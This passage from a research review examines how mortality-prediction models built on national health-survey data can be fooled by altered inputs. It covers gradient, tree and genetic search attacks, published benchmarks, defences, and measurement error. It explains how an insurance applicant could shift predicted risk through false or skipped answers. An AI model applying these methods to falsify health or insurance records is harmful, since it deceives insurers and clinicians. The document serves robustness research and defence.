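The size of the change in predicted risk in this example depends on the figures used for normal variation. The meta-analysis gives a range of 4.1% to 12.0% for glucose, and at 12.0% the worst case would lower the man's predicted risk to 4.7%. The variation figures all describe groups, and *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* notes that one person's variation can differ. Holding creatinine and C-reactive protein constant also makes the worst case milder. Halving the C-reactive protein value would lower the score by another 0.066.

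### Gradient attacks on neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of an input depends on where the record already is. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xⱼ that give the rate at which the predicted risk f changes with each input near the current record. The fast gradient sign method uses these slopes once. In its general form, it is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

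where L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓL is its gradient. The method increases the error. A person who simply wants a low risk can go downhill on the risk itself, with a separate budget for each input:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ − εⱼ × sign(∂f/∂xⱼ)

In a linear score the slope is bⱼ everywhere, so this rule gives exactly the worst case derived above. In a curved model it can overshoot. Suppose a network has learned a U-shaped effect of body mass index (BMI) and adds (BMI − 24)²/100 to the log-odds of death. For a man with a BMI of 27, the term is 0.09 and its slope is positive. If his budget is 8 points, the fast gradient sign method moves his BMI to 19, where the term is 0.25 and his predicted risk is higher than before.

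Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = P(xᵏ − α × sign(∇f(xᵏ)))

Here xᵏ is the record after k steps, α is the step size, and P is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With steps of one point, the man reaches a BMI of 24, where the slope is zero, and stays there. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods and several related ones, most of which researchers first developed for images.

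A search that takes small steps can still settle on a low predicted risk that is not the lowest within the budget. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), therefore start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, and they halve the step size when progress stalls. A failed gradient attack does not prove that a network is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

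An attacker without the parameters can estimate the slopes by changing one input at a time and watching the output, which takes k + 1 queries for k inputs. Another option is to train a substitute model and attack that, since the altered record may also work on the target model. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) call this a transfer-based attack in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. The public NHANES files should make a substitute unusually easy to build, because the attacker can train it on data from the same people as the target model.

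### Thresholds in boosted trees

Neither gradient method works directly on boosted trees. The trees' prediction is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Where the slope is zero, the formulas leave every input unchanged.

A tree-based model can have a slope of zero at a person's values and still be sensitive to small changes in them. If a tree splits at a glucose of 5.5, a fall from 5.50 to 5.49 can change the prediction sharply, while a much larger fall from 5.49 to 5.00 may not change it at all. The effect of a small change therefore depends on how close the person's values are to the thresholds.

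Thresholds can also interact. A tree might add 0.4 to the log-odds of death if glucose is at least 5.5. If glucose is lower, the tree might add 0.4 when albumin is below 43 and subtract 0.2 otherwise. The man in the example has a glucose of 5.6 and an albumin of 42. A small decrease in his glucose or a small increase in his albumin would not change the tree's output on its own. Making both changes would lower the log-odds by 0.6, which an attacker who tried one input at a time would miss. If all the trees together had given him log-odds of −2.2, a risk of 10%, they would fall to −2.8, a risk of 5.7%.

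The prediction depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls, so the number of distinct cases is finite. With six inputs and ten thresholds within reach on each, there are 11⁶ combinations, or about 1.8 million, and a computer can check them all. With 20 inputs there are 11²⁰, which is far too many to check.

Integer programming, a method of optimising over whole-number choices, can find the best combination without checking each one. Let u equal 1 for every final branch in which the altered record ends up and 0 for all others, and let v be the amount that a branch adds to the log-odds. The solver minimises the sum of v × u over all branches, under these conditions:

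- The record ends up in exactly one final branch of each tree.
- Its values fit every question on the way to that branch.
- A value below one threshold is also below every higher threshold for the same input.
- No value leaves the attacker's budget.

If the solver finishes, it finds the exact worst case, the tree equivalent of the sum of |bⱼ|εⱼ. With hundreds of deep trees, it may take too long. An attacker can then use a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and mutates a population of altered records and keeps those that work best. Simonetto and colleagues use this kind of search alongside their gradient attack. A genetic search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on trees as well as networks, but it can miss the worst case.

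### What counts as a possible record

Every pixel in an image uses the same scale, and slight changes to thousands of them are hard to see. A health record has few values, each with its own unit and meaning, so each input needs its own perturbation budget. A budget of one unit for every input would make little sense for Phenotypic Age. One unit of alkaline phosphatase shifts the score by 0.002, whereas one unit of red cell distribution width, which is about 12 times its normal variation, shifts it by 0.33.

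Mixed units also make accidental errors possible. If someone enters the man's C-reactive protein in milligrams per litre instead of per decilitre, the value becomes ten times too large and the score rises by 0.22, almost as much as in the worst case above. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) simulated a similar error by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms in part of the test data for a boosted-tree mortality model trained on NHANES. The model treated higher weight as protective and misclassified many of the people who had died.

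Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the rules for a valid record into three groups. Some inputs, such as date of birth, must stay fixed. Values must have the right type and range, so a yes-or-no answer can't be 0.4. Related values must agree with each other. The table adds some survey items to the man's blood values and shows two ways to alter that record.

| Input | Original | Infeasible change | Feasible change |
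|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 58.5 | 60 |
| Height (cm) | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Weight (kg) | 85 | 85 | 82 |
| BMI | 29.4 | 26.9 | 28.4 |
| Smokes now (1 = every day, 2 = some days, 3 = not at all) | 1 | 1.6 | 3 |
| White cells (thousands per µL) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Lymphocytes (% of white cells) | 31 | 31 | 35 |
| Lymphocytes (thousands per µL) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In the infeasible version, the man has become younger, his BMI no longer matches his height and weight, and his smoking code doesn't exist. His lymphocyte count is also wrong, since it should be 31% of 6.0, or 1.9. The feasible version passes all of these checks. Its blood counts are consistent because only the number of white cells other than lymphocytes fell. Apart from rounding, these changes in the blood counts are the same ones the worst-case calculation produced. But if the form also asks how many cigarettes he smokes a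 day, he has to change that answer too.

Simonetto and colleagues build such rules into their gradient attack in two ways. They turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the violation. For BMI, the penalty would be

|BMI − weight / height²|

with height in metres. The attack then maximises the model's error minus the penalties. Penalties alone rarely make two values match exactly, so after each step a repair operation recalculates the derived value, here BMI, from the others. If the final record still breaks a rule, they count the attack as a failure.

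A record can satisfy every rule and still contain an unusual combination of values. He et al. measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between inputs. Suppose weight and waist size have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.03, but raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47, because few people are both heavier and slimmer than average. An insurer that checked this distance could flag the second record for review. It would be less likely to notice a smoker who claimed not to smoke, since many people of any age and build don't smoke.

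### Ranking, survival time and probability

The usual measures of attack success suit classifiers, which put each case into a category. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies. Lowering the man's predicted ten-year risk from 6.3% to 5.0% would not count as a success by that measure if the model predicted death only above 50%, but it could get him a cheaper policy from an insurer whose cutoff is 5.5%.

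A survival model gives an attacker several possible targets. He may want to change the probability of death within a stated time, the predicted survival time, or a person's place in the ranking. In a Cox or Gompertz model, one person's score controls all of them. If xb is the score and t the time in months, the Gompertz model behind Phenotypic Age gives the probability of surviving to t as

S(t) = exp(−e^xb × (e^(γt) − 1) / γ)

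The median survival time is the t at which S(t) equals one half. For the man in the example it is 30.8 years, and the altered blood values raise it to 33.1, though both figures are extrapolations beyond the follow-up in NHANES III. The alteration would also rank him below a man whose unaltered record gives a ten-year risk of 5.6%, whereas he previously ranked above him.

When many people alter their records, predicted survival times can change without affecting the C-index. If everyone's score fell by 0.230, every predicted survival time would become too long, but the C-index would stay the same, just as uniform upcoding leaves the AUROC unchanged. To damage the C-index, an attacker would have to lower the scores of people who will die early and raise those of people who will live long. A single applicant has no reason to do that, but researchers can use it as a stress test because they know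 when the people in their data died.

In a neural network with a separate output for each year, a small change to one person's inputs may lower their predicted one-year risk and raise their ten-year risk. A test of such a model therefore has to specify which year's prediction the attacker wants to make more favourable. Researchers also can't simply count censored participants towards robust accuracy, but they can still measure how much these participants' predicted risk changes.

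### Features of survey data that may affect fragility

Researchers have measured several features of survey data that could make mortality models more or less fragile. It is still unsettled how much each feature affects an attack, because no study seems to have compared attacks on survey models with and without it.

The best-documented factor is age, which dominates the predictions of Phenotypic Age and other NHANES models. In Liu and colleagues' data, age alone predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.855, and Phenotypic Age raised this only to 0.879. The worst-case shift of 0.230 in the example equals the effect of 2.9 years of age, while the age gap between a 20-year-old and an 84-year-old shifts the score by 5.1. Small changes to blood values therefore matter far more among people of the same age than across a whole population. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in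 a neural network's prediction for a 74-year-old man in an early NHANES sample. His age and sex stood out when he was compared with the general population, but his physical activity, which a person can misreport, counted for much more when he was compared with other older men.

Most of these samples contain few deaths. Liu and colleagues had 871 deaths among 11,432 adults, only 32 of them among people aged 20 to 39. Their estimate of the effect of Phenotypic Age was therefore less certain in that group, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 18% per year, compared with 6% to 9% for ages 65 to 84. With so few deaths, a flexible model can fit a chance pattern, so that its predicted risk changes steeply or jumps where the true risk does not. An attacker could exploit such an error, though a strong penalty on complexity would make the error less likely.

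Correlated laboratory values could make a model either less or more vulnerable to falsified inputs. *Systemic immune inflammation mediates the association of serum omega-3 and omega-6* reports a correlation of 0.99 between versions of Phenotypic Age with and without C-reactive protein in NHANES 1999–2010. Much of the agreement comes from age, which is in both versions, but the result also suggests that the score relies little on that protein. When a model spreads its weight over overlapping inputs, falsifying one of them changes the predicted risk less. However, a poorly constrained regression can give two near-duplicates large coefficients with opposite signs, such as +2.0 and −1.8 per standard deviation. In unaltered data the two inputs rise together, and a rise of one standard deviation in both has a net effect of 0.2. If an attacker instead raises the first and lowers the second by the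 same amount, the effect is 3.8. A check on the Mahalanobis distance would be most useful against this kind of attack.

Extreme values are rare, so a model has little data on them. A linear score extends the same straight line to these values. At a glucose of 20 mmol/L, which a person with uncontrolled diabetes might have, Phenotypic Age multiplies the death rate by about 17 relative to a glucose of 5.6. A normal 5% variation in glucose also shifts the score more at that level, by 0.20 instead of 0.05, because it is larger in absolute terms. Lacher and colleagues expect within-person variation to be greater in unhealthy people than in their fairly healthy sample, which would make the score vary even more. A tree model's prediction, by contrast, stays flat beyond the last threshold.

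Survey models also have fewer inputs than image models, so there are fewer small changes to add up. Levine and colleagues chose a stronger penalty than the one that minimised prediction error because they expected a score with fewer markers to be more robust. They were not considering attackers, though, and a model with few inputs can still be easy to manipulate if it puts a lot of weight on an answer that nobody checks.

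## What attack experiments have measured

No one seems to have published an attack on a mortality model trained on NHANES or any other national survey. The closest test is an error that Chen and colleagues simulated, in which pounds replaced kilograms. That simulated an accident affecting a single input, whereas an attacker would search for the change that helps most. Nobody has measured, for example, how many people who died within five years would still get a high-risk rating from IMPACT if each had altered a few answers.

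The nearest evidence comes from models that resemble survey models in predicting death or another health outcome, using the same algorithms, or taking one row of mixed answers and measurements per person. All the experiments in this section test evasion. The section on errors and manipulation in the training data covers backdoor attacks.

### Hiding deaths in intensive-care records

The outcome most similar to mortality in health surveys is in WIDS, a dataset on whether intensive-care patients survived, with 186 inputs per patient. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine models that predict this outcome. They gave the attacker full access to each model and used Simonetto and colleagues' Constrained Adaptive Attack, running 10 steps of its gradient attack and then 100 rounds of its slower genetic search. The genetic search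 aims for a wrong prediction, a small change and a record that breaks no rules. WIDS comes with 31 linear rules, and such a rule might require that a patient's lowest heart rate of the day is no higher than the highest.

The data, the rules and seven of the nine models come from TabularBench, an earlier benchmark by the same group in which every deep neural network covered was vulnerable. Djilani and colleagues added two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train such a model once, on a large collection of synthetic tables. The user can then get a prediction without further training by supplying labelled records, called the context, along with the new record.

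The scores in the table are recall on the positive class. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 9% of patients were in this class, so the class is presumably death. The attacker therefore tries to make patients who died look like survivors, which is also what a life insurance applicant in poor health would want. For the last column, the researchers altered records to fool each of the other eight models, then tested them on the model in that row. The column gives the lowest recall from those eight tests.

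| Model | Type | Recall before attack (%) | After direct attack (%) | After best transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 |
| Random forest | Trees | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| STG | Neural network that selects inputs | 77.6 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| RLN | Neural network | 77.5 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| VIME | Neural network | 72.3 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 75.5 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
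| TabNet | Neural network | 79.7 | 5.5 | 47.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 70.7 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 75.5 | 30.5 | 56.4 |

Of every 100 patients who died, XGBoost identified about 80 before the direct attack and 36 after it. TabNet identified almost the same number before the attack but only about 6 after it. Comparing the two models only on unaltered records would not have revealed this difference in robustness.

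These scores are upper limits on robustness, because a longer search finds more successful changes. When Djilani and colleagues raised the number of rounds of genetic search from 50 to 200, the two foundation models' recall fell further on WIDS and by more than half on URL, a dataset of phishing links.

Whether such an attack is plausible depends on its perturbation budget, which was a distance of 0.5. Djilani and colleagues do not convert it into clinical units. Suppose that every input runs from 0 to 1 and that the budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered records:

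√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₈₆²) ≤ 0.5

An attacker could use the whole perturbation budget to move one input by half its range. For systolic blood pressure recorded between 80 and 200 mmHg, that would be 60 mmHg, which a nurse would probably notice. The attacker could instead move all 186 inputs by 3.7% of their ranges, or about 4 mmHg for blood pressure. Each of these changes could pass for ordinary variation, but only someone with access to the hospital's database could coordinate all of them.

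### Attacks without access to the model

An insurance applicant will rarely have access to the insurer's model, so the transferred attacks in the table are more realistic than the direct ones. They were weaker than direct attacks on every model, though only slightly for the random forest. XGBoost still identified 57% of deaths after the most damaging transferred attack, compared with 36% after the direct one. A real attacker also wouldn't know in advance which substitute model works best. When the records were built against the random forest, XGBoost still identified 72% of deaths.

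Transferred attacks did much better on LCLD, a dataset of credit applications. XGBoost's recall fell from 67.9% to 10.3% under direct attack and to 10.2% with records built against VIME. The random forest's recall fell to 27.5% under direct attack but to 6.5% with the VIME records, so the direct search must have missed many changes that would have made the forest misclassify records. How well an attack transfers seems to depend heavily on the data, and no one has measured it for a survey.

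Djilani and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the type of foundation model but not its exact context. On WIDS, TabPFNv2's recall fell to 36.9% when the attacker had a tenth of the context, 35.4% with other records from the same source, and 30.8% with the exact context. Partial knowledge was less useful against TabICL, whose recall was 50.4%, 40.3% and 30.5% in the same three cases. With the public NHANES files, an attacker could often start from the exact training data, though a developer who used the restricted 2022 death linkage would be somewhat better protected.

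An attacker can also work by submitting altered records and watching the output. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, did this with survival models trained on the records of a US university hospital. The models predicted the time until acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from diagnosis and drug codes. Patients had five visits each and an average of 66 codes. The attack has three steps:

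1. It tries removing each code or adding a related one, and records the change ΔF in the predicted survival time.
2. It scores each option as ΔF × e^(λs), where s is the similarity between the original and altered records and λ is a constant that sets how much similarity counts.
3. It makes the changes in order of score, tries replacements as well as removals, and keeps those that move the prediction the right way. It stops when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity would fall below 0.90.

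Making 11 changes to one patient's record of 44 codes shortened the predicted survival time by 28%. A patient who wanted to look like an urgent case would want this kind of change.

Attacks on whole groups had larger effects but were less realistic. Among 3,549 test patients, the C-index of CoxCC, a neural version of the Cox model, fell from 0.711 to 0.084. At that level, the model put about 92% of comparable pairs in the wrong order, which is much worse than guessing. Three other neural survival models started between 0.624 and 0.693 and ended between 0.057 and 0.069. The attacks used the patients' true outcomes to shorten the predicted survival of those with no recorded kidney injury and lengthen it for those who had one, which an outsider could not do without already knowing who would fall ill.

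Most of the drop in CoxCC's C-index came from reversing the order of these two groups. When Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues considered only patients with a recorded injury, the attack lowered it from 0.549 to 0.455. DeepHit, another of the four models, still dropped sharply in that test, from 0.653 to 0.064. In the full group, random changes lowered CoxCC's C-index only to 0.641, so much of the attack's effect came from searching for harmful changes.

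### Simple models and complex ones

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of attacks on tabular data. It tested five attacks with full access to the model on eleven datasets, on subjects such as income, electricity prices, wine quality and breast tumours. The models were logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, a more elaborate kind of neural network. On the eight datasets with only numerical inputs, logistic regression was consistently the most vulnerable, and its errors often rose abruptly once the allowed change to the inputs reached a particular size. On the income data, attacks needed larger changes to make the transformers fail as often as the other two models.

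A plausible reason is that the same direction of change works for every record in a linear model, while in a more complex model the attacker has to find a new direction for each record and may fail.

One of the benchmark's own results shows such a failure. When He et al. used an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in several steps, its success rate against one of the transformers on a physics dataset fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the model cannot have become safer. When they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the success rate stayed high.

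The benchmark also makes weak models look more fragile because it counts every altered record the model gets wrong as a successful attack, including those it got wrong before the attack. On another physics dataset, logistic regression misclassified 36% of unaltered records, compared with 27% for the better transformer.

Scholten's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, found the same problem in a foundation model. It compares TabPFN with logistic regression, support vector machines and standard neural networks. Under direct gradient attacks on a breast cancer dataset, TabPFN appeared much more robust than logistic regression and the support vector machine, but records built to fool those two simpler models also fooled TabPFN almost every time. The direct attacks had missed this weakness because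 they changed the records in the wrong directions, and attacking the simpler models produced better ones. The same happened on a spam dataset and, mainly at larger attack budgets, on sonar data, but results on radar data were mixed.

Djilani and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the phishing data, TabICL's recall was 82.9% under the gradient attack alone, but fell to 20.2% when they added the genetic search, which does not need gradients.

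A model's complexity is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness. In the intensive-care table, the two most robust models and the most fragile one are all neural networks. RLN did well there, but its recall fell from 68.1% to 0.0% on the credit data, where STG kept a recall of 52.6%. STG learns to ignore some of its inputs, which may leave an attacker fewer inputs to exploit.

Models with nearly identical accuracy can also have different weaknesses. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three models whose average accuracy on 49 datasets was between 85.4% and 86.4%. TabPFNv2 behaved as if it took a vote among the most similar records in its context, and TabICLv2 as if it compared each record with the average record of each class. The researchers designed perturbations to exploit each mechanism and report that the models failed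 as predicted.

The attack experiments lack the most useful comparison for survey models, which is between the robustness of XGBoost and logistic regression. TabAttackBench leaves out boosted trees, and Djilani and colleagues leave out logistic regression. Lin and colleagues found almost no difference in AUROC between the two, so a developer could reasonably choose whichever is more robust.

### Attacked records as a defence

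Djilani and colleagues also tried to protect the two foundation models by changing the context rather than the models themselves. They divided the context into five parts, attacked the records in one part while the model used the other four, and put the altered records back with their true labels. They repeated this for each part, for up to 20 rounds. Each new attack started from the original record, so the total change never exceeded the defence's budget of 0.3.

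On WIDS, the defence raised TabPFNv2's recall under attack from 30.8% to 51.5% and TabICL's from 30.5% to 54.7%. Retraining the models' weights on attacked records, the more conventional approach, gave recall of only 31.1% and 32.2%, respectively. The defence slightly reduced performance on unaltered data. TabICL's precision fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, so it flagged about 3.4 patients, rather than 3.1, for every death it identified.

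The defended models were still less robust than RLN and STG were without a defence. The protection also depended on the attack used to create it. When the researchers built the defence with the gradient attack alone, TabPFNv2's recall on the phishing data rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under that attack, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under the full attack. Testing with only the gradient attack would have made the defence look almost completely successful.

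Recall alone can be misleading too, because it ignores false alarms. After conventional training on attacked records, TabNet's recall on unaltered records was 98.4% on WIDS and 0% on the credit data, which suggests that the model had learned to give nearly everyone within each dataset the same label.

### Whether realistic changes weaken an attack

TabAttackBench used the Mahalanobis distance to count how many altered records were statistical outliers. The attacks that succeeded most reliably also produced the most outliers. In the income data, nearly all records altered by the fast gradient sign method and its two multi-step versions were outliers. The Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool both look for the smallest change that flips a prediction. On the same data, the Carlini and Wagner attack produced 14% to 34% outliers, depending on the model, but often failed to change the prediction.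 DeepFool produced 20% to 46% and usually succeeded, so more realistic records do not always mean a lower success rate.

On the breast tumour data, however, even these two attacks produced 67% to 93% outliers. That dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of which rise and fall together, so a small change to some of them creates an unusual combination. Attacks on panels of related blood values might also produce many outliers.

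Some of the realism figures in the benchmark by He and colleagues are hard to reconcile with its stated budget, which lets the gradient attacks in this comparison change each input by at most 0.3. In a dataset with five inputs, the straight-line distance could then be at most √5 × 0.3, or 0.67, but they report 1.27 for one attack. At least some changes were probably larger than 0.3, which would make the attacks look less realistic than they need to be.

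A budget of 0.3 is very large for a health record. He and colleagues scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and tested budgets from 0.01 to 1. If a survey's albumin values ran from 20 to 55 g/L, a budget of 0.03 would allow a change of about 1 g/L, roughly the normal variation within one person. A budget of 0.3 would allow a change of 10.5 g/L, enough to turn a normal result into a clearly abnormal one. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any value with any other. Random noise alone produced errors in up to 65.9% of records in the benchmark, so high success rates at large budgets are weak evidence of an effective attack.

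The attack on hospital records was more effective when it took similarity to the original record into account in ranking possible changes. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also tested a version that ignored similarity in the ranking but stopped at the same limit. It was less effective, leaving CoxCC with a C-index of 0.092 instead of 0.084, and another model with 0.299 instead of 0.059. An attack that starts with inconspicuous changes can make more of them before it reaches the limit.

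The similarity score comes from a neural network and is a poor guide to what a doctor would notice. The adversarial attacks most often added a false diagnosis of heart attack (12.4% of attacks), which is a serious change to a patient's record whatever its similarity score.

A small budget does not guarantee realistic perturbations either. In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 1,006 adults in Moscow who had been in hospital with COVID-19 would have lasting symptoms six months later. They tested a graph neural network with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. They describe the perturbations as similar to laboratory measurement noise, but the model had no laboratory inputs. It used age, smoking and existing illnesses, and only age was continuous.

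The published quartiles imply a standard deviation of roughly 13 to 15 years for age. If the budgets applied to standardised age, a budget of 0.1 would allow a change of about 1.4 years, and 0.3 about 4 years. Ages in hospital records are seldom wrong by that much. For a yes-or-no input such as smoking, a false answer would change the value by 1, and a change of 0.1 matches no possible answer. The test therefore does not represent laboratory noise or false answers.

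Its results are also difficult to interpret. The average AUROC fell from 0.589 to 0.503 under the single-step attack with a budget of 0.1, but only to 0.536 under the multi-step attack with a budget of 0.3. As in TabAttackBench, the larger budget should have done at least as much damage, so the multi-step attack must have missed more damaging changes. It took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move an input at most 0.2 from its starting point and could not cover the full budget. The model was also close to chance before either attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

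### What carries over to a survey model

The result for XGBoost on intensive-care data is probably the most relevant, because IMPACT and several other NHANES models also use boosted trees. It shows that such a model can miss more than half of the deaths it would otherwise identify, even when the altered records obey a set of rules. The size of that drop can't be applied to survey models, because the attacker could change any of 186 inputs, many of which a patient could never influence. In the five-variable model of Lin and colleagues, an applicant who can't alter his blood could change only his answer about physical activity. Scholten found that TabPFN became more vulnerable as the number of inputs grew, which also suggests that a survey model with few inputs would be harder to manipulate.

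The attack on hospital records depends on patients' long histories, which surveys lack. An attacker can add, remove or replace codes at any of several hospital visits. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions at one visit, so an attacker can't add items and can only change an answer or leave it blank. Having a single visit may not protect the model much, though. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found that 63% of the added codes and about half of the removed ones were in the most recent of the five visits.

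The gradient attacks in TabAttackBench have the opposite limitation. Against neural networks, four of the five attacks changed most numerical inputs in the income data but almost no categorical ones, such as marital status. Many survey questions are categorical, including the ones about smoking and diagnoses that people have most reason to answer falsely. A survey model could withstand these four attacks and still be easy to fool with one false answer to a categorical question.

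Categorical answers also allow a better test, because a computer can check every possible combination. If an applicant can falsify the answers to five questions with four options each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, versions of the record. Researchers could run this test on the public NHANES files by holding age, sex and laboratory values fixed and recording how far each person's predicted risk falls. They would need to exclude inconsistent combinations of answers.

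## Measurement error, missing answers and models that fail to react

An input can be wrong even if no one tampered with it. A nurse may use the wrong blood pressure cuff, a laboratory may change the chemistry of a test, or a tired participant may skip a question. These errors aren't chosen to change a particular prediction, so a typical one does less damage than an attack of the same size. But they can affect thousands of records at once, and penalties don't prevent them.

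### Devices, laboratories and question wording

For two decades, physicians measured blood pressure in NHANES with a stethoscope and a mercury gauge. CDC stopped using this method after the 2017–2018 cycle, and technicians now use an automatic device. IMPACT's training data cover 1999–2014, so any blood pressure readings in them came from the old method.

On average, the two methods agree well. *Comparing Blood Pressure Values Obtained by Two Different Protocols* (Ostchega, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2021) compared them on 4,477 adults during a single visit, in random order. Mercury readings averaged 1.5 mmHg higher for systolic pressure (the upper figure) and 1.3 mmHg lower for diastolic pressure. The systolic gap was close to zero in men, 3.0 mmHg in women and 4.6 mmHg in people who needed an extra-large cuff. Changing the device can therefore shift the predicted risks of women and heavier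 people relative to everyone else's.

The differences for individuals were much larger. The published correlation and the spread of the readings imply that a typical person's automatic reading was about 9 mmHg above or below the value predicted from the mercury reading. Some of that gap reflected real changes in blood pressure, because the two measurements were roughly 50 minutes apart. The methods put similar shares of adults above the limit for high blood pressure (38.6% and 37.3%), but often not the same adults. The automatic device missed between 16% and 31% of those above the limit by the mercury method, depending on the group. These differences hardly affect a national estimate, but they could easily move one person across a threshold in a tree model.

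Ordinary clinics measure blood pressure less carefully than NHANES does. *Disparities in Blood Pressure Measurement* describes a trial in which using a regular cuff on people who needed an extra-large one overstated systolic pressure by roughly 20 mmHg. *Blood Pressure Measurement Biases in Clinical Settings, Alabama, 2010–2011* cites a study of patients with hypertension whose readings were 8.3 mmHg higher under the usual clinic routine than under a strict protocol. If a model trained on NHANES treats high blood pressure as a risk, it will tend to overstate the risk of patients whose readings are too high.

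A second input that carries similar information can limit the effect of a measurement error. *Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence* found that understating every systolic reading in a Canadian survey by 10 mmHg would lower the estimated prevalence of hypertension only from 23.8% to 22.2%, because many people would still be counted as hypertensive based on their medication.

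Laboratory methods change too. The Cleveland Clinic re-analysed about 190 stored blood samples from each of four NHANES periods between 1988 and 2004 so that CDC could check the creatinine values against a reference method. As a result, NHANES's *Lab 18–Biochemistry Profile* (2006) "highly recommended" correcting the 1999–2000 values. A developer who overlooks this trains the model on shifted values. In Phenotypic Age, a laboratory bias of 10 µmol/L in creatinine changes the score as much as a 1.2-year difference in age does. When a new method gives systematically different results, the survey's statisticians release a conversion equation, according to *Assessing laboratory method validations for informing inference across survey cycles*. The equation removes bias shared by all samples, but not the random error in each one.

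The same person can give different answers when a question is worded differently. A man who smokes only cigars can truthfully answer no to a question about cigarettes and yes to one about nicotine products. If a developer trains a model on answers to the NHANES question and an insurer puts a shorter question on its form, the two "smoker" columns may record different things.

### Filling in missing answers

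Most models need a value for every input, so the developer has to decide how to handle a missing answer. Suppose smoking adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death in a logistic model, and 20% of the people in the training data smoke. An applicant who admits to smoking gets a predicted risk of 10%. If he denied it, the model would predict 4.8%.

If a smoker leaves the smoking question blank and the developer fills it with the average, 0.2, his predicted risk is 5.5%. Skipping the question lowers his predicted risk almost as much as lying would, and he has made no false statement. A non-smoker who skips it by accident also gets 5.5%, which is slightly too high. Filling every blank with "smoker" would remove the advantage of skipping the question, but it would double the predicted risk for that non-smoker.

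Some developers treat "missing" as a separate answer, so the model learns the death rate of survey participants who skipped the question. That rate may not apply to insurance applicants, because survey participants may skip a question when they are tired or ill, while applicants may skip it because the true answer would cost them money. An attacker who can alter the training data can also use missing values as the trigger for a backdoor.

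Filling in missing values can hide danger in hospital data as well. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on intensive-care records in which missing readings were filled in with the last reading from the same 48 hours, or with a normal value if there was no earlier reading. If a patient's blood pressure collapses between two measurements, the data keep the earlier, healthier value until someone measures again. The networks also received a marker for each filled-in value, which could help them learn to give it less weight.

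A more cautious approach is to calculate the prediction for every possible answer. For the applicant above, this gives a range from 4.8% to 10%. If an insurer's cutoff lies inside that range, the insurer needs to ask him again.

### Dangerous states that models missed

Pias and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the inputs are correct but the model barely reacts to them. Their mortality models use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The measurements come from one of two American datasets, which have 21,139 and 30,681 records.

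Few patients in an ordinary test set have extreme readings, so the researchers generated new ones:

1. They chose real patients who had survived and whose vital signs were in the ideal range.
2. They moved one or more vital signs into a range that the medical literature describes as critical, and left the rest alone. In the largest group of cases, six vital signs changed together.
3. They varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye, verbal and movement responses, to represent brain injuries.
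4. They created 12 cases of gradual decline with gradient ascent, repeatedly changing a healthy record in the direction that most increased a model's error.

The last step uses the same mathematics as a gradient attack, but the altered record represents a patient who really is getting worse, so a good model should change its prediction.

The procedure produced 177,507 cases. The table shows the share of these cases that three of the models missed by predicting a risk below the alarm threshold of about 22%. An LSTM is a neural network that processes measurements in time order. The channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately.

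| Generated state | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in the critical range | 62.3% | 62.2% | 77.6% |
| Several vital signs in the critical range | 93.8% | 54.3% | 30.7% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Pias and colleagues reported that the mortality models missed 66% of injuries overall. The LSTM did best on the gradual declines partly because the researchers used its gradients to create them.

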